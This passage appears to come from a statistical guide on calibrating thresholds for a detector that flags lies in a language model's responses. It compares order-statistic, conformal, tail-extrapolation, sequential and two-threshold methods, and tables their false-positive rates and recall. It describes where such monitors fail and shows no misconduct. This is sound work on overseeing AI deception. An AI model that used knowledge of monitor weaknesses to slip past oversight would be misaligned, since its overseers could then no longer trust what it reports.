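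Errors are harder to fix when honest responses are of mixed types. Suppose 0.2% of honest responses are odd replies that all score around 6, and the rest are standard normal. About 14% of samples of 1,000 contain no odd replies. The threshold fitted for a 0.1% false-positive rate is then close to 3.09 and flags 0.3% of honest responses, three times the target. If a sample contains two odd replies, matching the mean and variance of the 50 excesses gives a shape of 0.27 and a threshold of about 4.6. The detector still flags all the odd replies, so its actual false-positive rate is 0.2%, and recall drops to 6%. The tail formula assumes that the scores just above the cut-off are informative about those far above it, but here the two groups come from different kinds of response.

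In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) study error rates below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of honest responses. Only extrapolation can hit such a target. With 100 honest responses and a 0.1% target, a threshold at the highest score has less than a 10% chance of having a low enough true error rate. They instead set the threshold above the highest score, by a margin estimated from roughly the top √*n* scores. Their proof requires the scores to have a light tail that quickly approaches the generalised Pareto form, which excludes log-normal scores, for example. They describe their analysis as an optimistic scenario.

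There is little direct evidence about how well such thresholds work at these rates. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), a paper on monitoring data streams for contamination, notes that the method can in principle reach rates below one in *n*, but doesn't test it at those rates. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) describes a threshold of this kind as "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee".

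A researcher who extrapolates anyway should at least choose the cut-off beforehand. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) describes a detector for errors in matrix multiplication that needed a false-positive rate of about 2.4 in ten billion for each row, far too low to measure. The researchers wrote down their extrapolation method before they examined the tail, so they couldn't pick the cut-off that gave the most convenient threshold.

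### Collecting honest responses in stages

Extrapolation makes most sense when no more data can be collected, but more honest responses usually can be. A model can answer another 10,000 everyday questions in an afternoon. In the normal example, increasing the number of honest responses from 1,000 to 10,000 moves the order-statistic threshold for a 1% target from the fifth-highest score to the 84th-highest. The actual false-positive rate then averages 0.84% instead of 0.5%, and recall rises from 66% to 73%, without any assumption about the tail.

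Collecting honest responses in stages avoids gathering more than necessary, but an ordinary confidence limit doesn't account for repeated checks. The simplest correction is to fix the number of checks in advance and divide the 5% risk of error equally among them. With three planned checks, each uses a confidence level of 98.3%. Showing at the first check that the false-positive rate is below 1% then takes 408 honest responses with no false alarms, compared with 299 if only one check is planned.

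A different statistic allows a check after every response. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, use it to test many thresholds on one sample, but it also works for one fixed threshold and a stream of new honest responses. After *e* false alarms and *c* correct passes, calculate

*B* = (1/α) ∫₀^α (*r*/α)ᵉ((1 − *r*)/(1 − α))ᶜ d*r*.

The expression inside the integral compares how well two false-positive rates fit the data: the limit α and a lower rate *r*. *B* averages this comparison over all rates below α. It starts at 1, rises a little with every correct pass and drops with every false alarm. If the true rate is α or higher, the expected value of *B* never increases, and Ville's inequality implies that *B* has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore stop as soon as *B* reaches 20 and claim with 95% confidence that the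 true rate is below α.

With a 1% limit and no false alarms, *B* passes 20 after 449 responses. If the true rate is 0.5% and false alarms occur at that rate, *B* passes 20 after about 2,600. A fixed sample of about 1,900 would have roughly an 80% chance of supporting the same claim. The staged design needs more responses in both cases, but it can stop early when the detector raises few false alarms, and testing can continue after an unlucky run of them.

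If the researcher raises the threshold partway through, the new threshold needs fresh responses and its own share of the risk. Allowing a 2.5% risk for the first threshold, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous risk for each later one keeps the total below 5%. The values of *B* for the first two thresholds are then 40 and 80.

### Accepting a higher target

When more responses aren't available, Tong, Feng and Li advise raising either the target α or the tolerance δ. Either change weakens the guarantee but leaves the threshold at the highest honest score. Raising the target is usually easier to explain. By the rule of three, a threshold at the highest of 100 honest scores has a false-positive rate below 3% with 95% confidence, and one at the highest of 1,000 has a rate below 0.3%.

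To help with this choice, Tong, Feng and Li plot the high-confidence limit on the false-positive rate against upper and lower limits on recall. They call the result an NP-ROC band. The next table gives a simplified version for 1,000 honest responses and the normal example.

| Threshold at | 95% limit on the true rate | Average true rate | Recall at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest score | 0.30% | 0.1% | 46% |
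| 2nd highest | 0.47% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 5th highest | 0.91% | 0.5% | 66% |
| 10th highest | 1.6% | 1.0% | 75% |
| 13th highest | 1.9% | 1.3% | 78% |

Raising the limit from 1% to 2% increases recall by 12 points, which may be a good trade if reviewers can handle the extra false alarms. The 5% tolerance applies to each limit separately, so a researcher who compares all five rows before picking one should use a tolerance of 1% for each.

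An example from Tong, Feng and Li shows how much a target error rate may have to be relaxed. They predicted state-led mass killings from 6,365 historical records, only 60 of which preceded a killing, and wanted to limit the share of killings they failed to predict. Half of the 60 went to training, which left 30 to set the threshold. The lowest error rate that 30 cases can guarantee with 90% confidence is 7.4%. They suggested a limit of about 20%, because a stricter one would have raised too many false warnings.

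### Leaving uncertain cases undecided

Sometimes no single threshold gives both an acceptable false-positive rate and an acceptable recall. Rava and Gang's method uses two. Applied to lie detection, the detector flags responses above the upper threshold, passes those below the lower one, and leaves the rest undecided. The method's two error rates are the share of decided honest responses that the detector flags and the share of decided lies that it passes.

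The researcher sets a limit for each error rate and needs a calibration sample of both honest responses and lies. For every pair of thresholds, the algorithm counts the decisions and errors in each group and calculates *B* for that group. It keeps the pairs for which both values are high enough, then takes the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper threshold among them. Both error rates are then below their limits with 95% confidence, even though the algorithm has searched every pair.

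The simulations used normally distributed scores, 10% limits on both error rates and 500 calibration examples of each kind. When the two distributions were 2 standard deviations apart, the method left 42.2% of cases undecided. Knowing the true distributions would have cut this to 19.4%, so more than half of the indecision came from the limited sample. At 3 standard deviations apart, the figures were 1.7% and zero. A competing method that matched the observed error rates to the limits left fewer cases undecided, but exceeded at least one limit in about half to three-quarters of the simulations.

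The method can leave many more cases undecided on real data. On records used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, it left 64% undecided with limits of 25%, and 95.8% with limits of 20%.

When lies are rare, the number of undecided honest responses is a serious problem. In the normal example, suppose the error limits are 1% for honest responses and 10% for lies. Even with perfect knowledge of both distributions, the upper threshold would be about 2.34 and the lower one about 1.61, and about 4.4% of honest responses would fall between them. In a million mostly honest responses, that is about 44,000 undecided cases in addition to nearly 10,000 false alarms. If reviewers have to read all the undecided cases, the detector in effect has a single threshold of 1.61 and a false-positive rate of 5.4%.

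Leaving cases undecided is useful only if there is a better way to handle them, such as running a slower second detector. It also doesn't solve the shortage of calibration data. Meeting a 1% limit could require up to 533 decided honest responses with no errors, and the method also needs verified lies.

### The methods at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 honest responses

The next table compares three ways of setting the threshold. Each cell gives the score or scores used and the 95% range of the true false-positive rate. The ranges in the last column are approximate and assume normally distributed scores.

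| Target | Honest responses | Order-statistic rule, 95% confidence | Conformal rule | Generalised Pareto fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | not possible | highest: 0.03% to 3.6% | top 20: 0.2% to 3.5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 5th highest: 0.16% to 1.0% | 10th highest: 0.48% to 1.7% | top 50: 0.56% to 1.7% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 84th highest: 0.67% to 1.0% | 100th highest: 0.81% to 1.2% | top 500: 0.83% to 1.2% |
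| 0.1% | 100 | not possible | flags nothing | top 20: 0.003% to 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | not possible | highest: 0.003% to 0.37% | top 50: 0.02% to 0.38% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 5th highest: 0.016% to 0.10% | 10th highest: 0.05% to 0.17% | top 200: 0.06% to 0.16% |

With 100 honest responses, none of the three methods gives a dependable 1% threshold, and a 0.1% target is not achievable unless the scores are known to be normal. The sensible choices are to collect at least 199 more honest responses, or to use the highest honest score as the threshold and claim only that the false-positive rate is below 3%.

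With 1,000 honest responses, the order-statistic rule can guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 1%, but it lowers recall by about 9 points in the normal example. The conformal rule avoids that loss, but its true rate exceeds 1% almost half the time. For a 0.1% target, the tail fit mainly prevents one extreme score from pushing the threshold far too high. It barely reduces the risk that the true rate is three or four times the target, so collecting another 1,995 honest responses is a better use of time than refining the fit.

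With 10,000 honest responses, guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 1% lowers recall by only about 2 points, so there is little reason to use another method. At 0.1%, the guarantee lowers recall from 46% to about 39%. A tail fit would recover most of that loss if its shape were right, but a small group of unusual honest responses could still put the true false-positive rate well above 0.1%.
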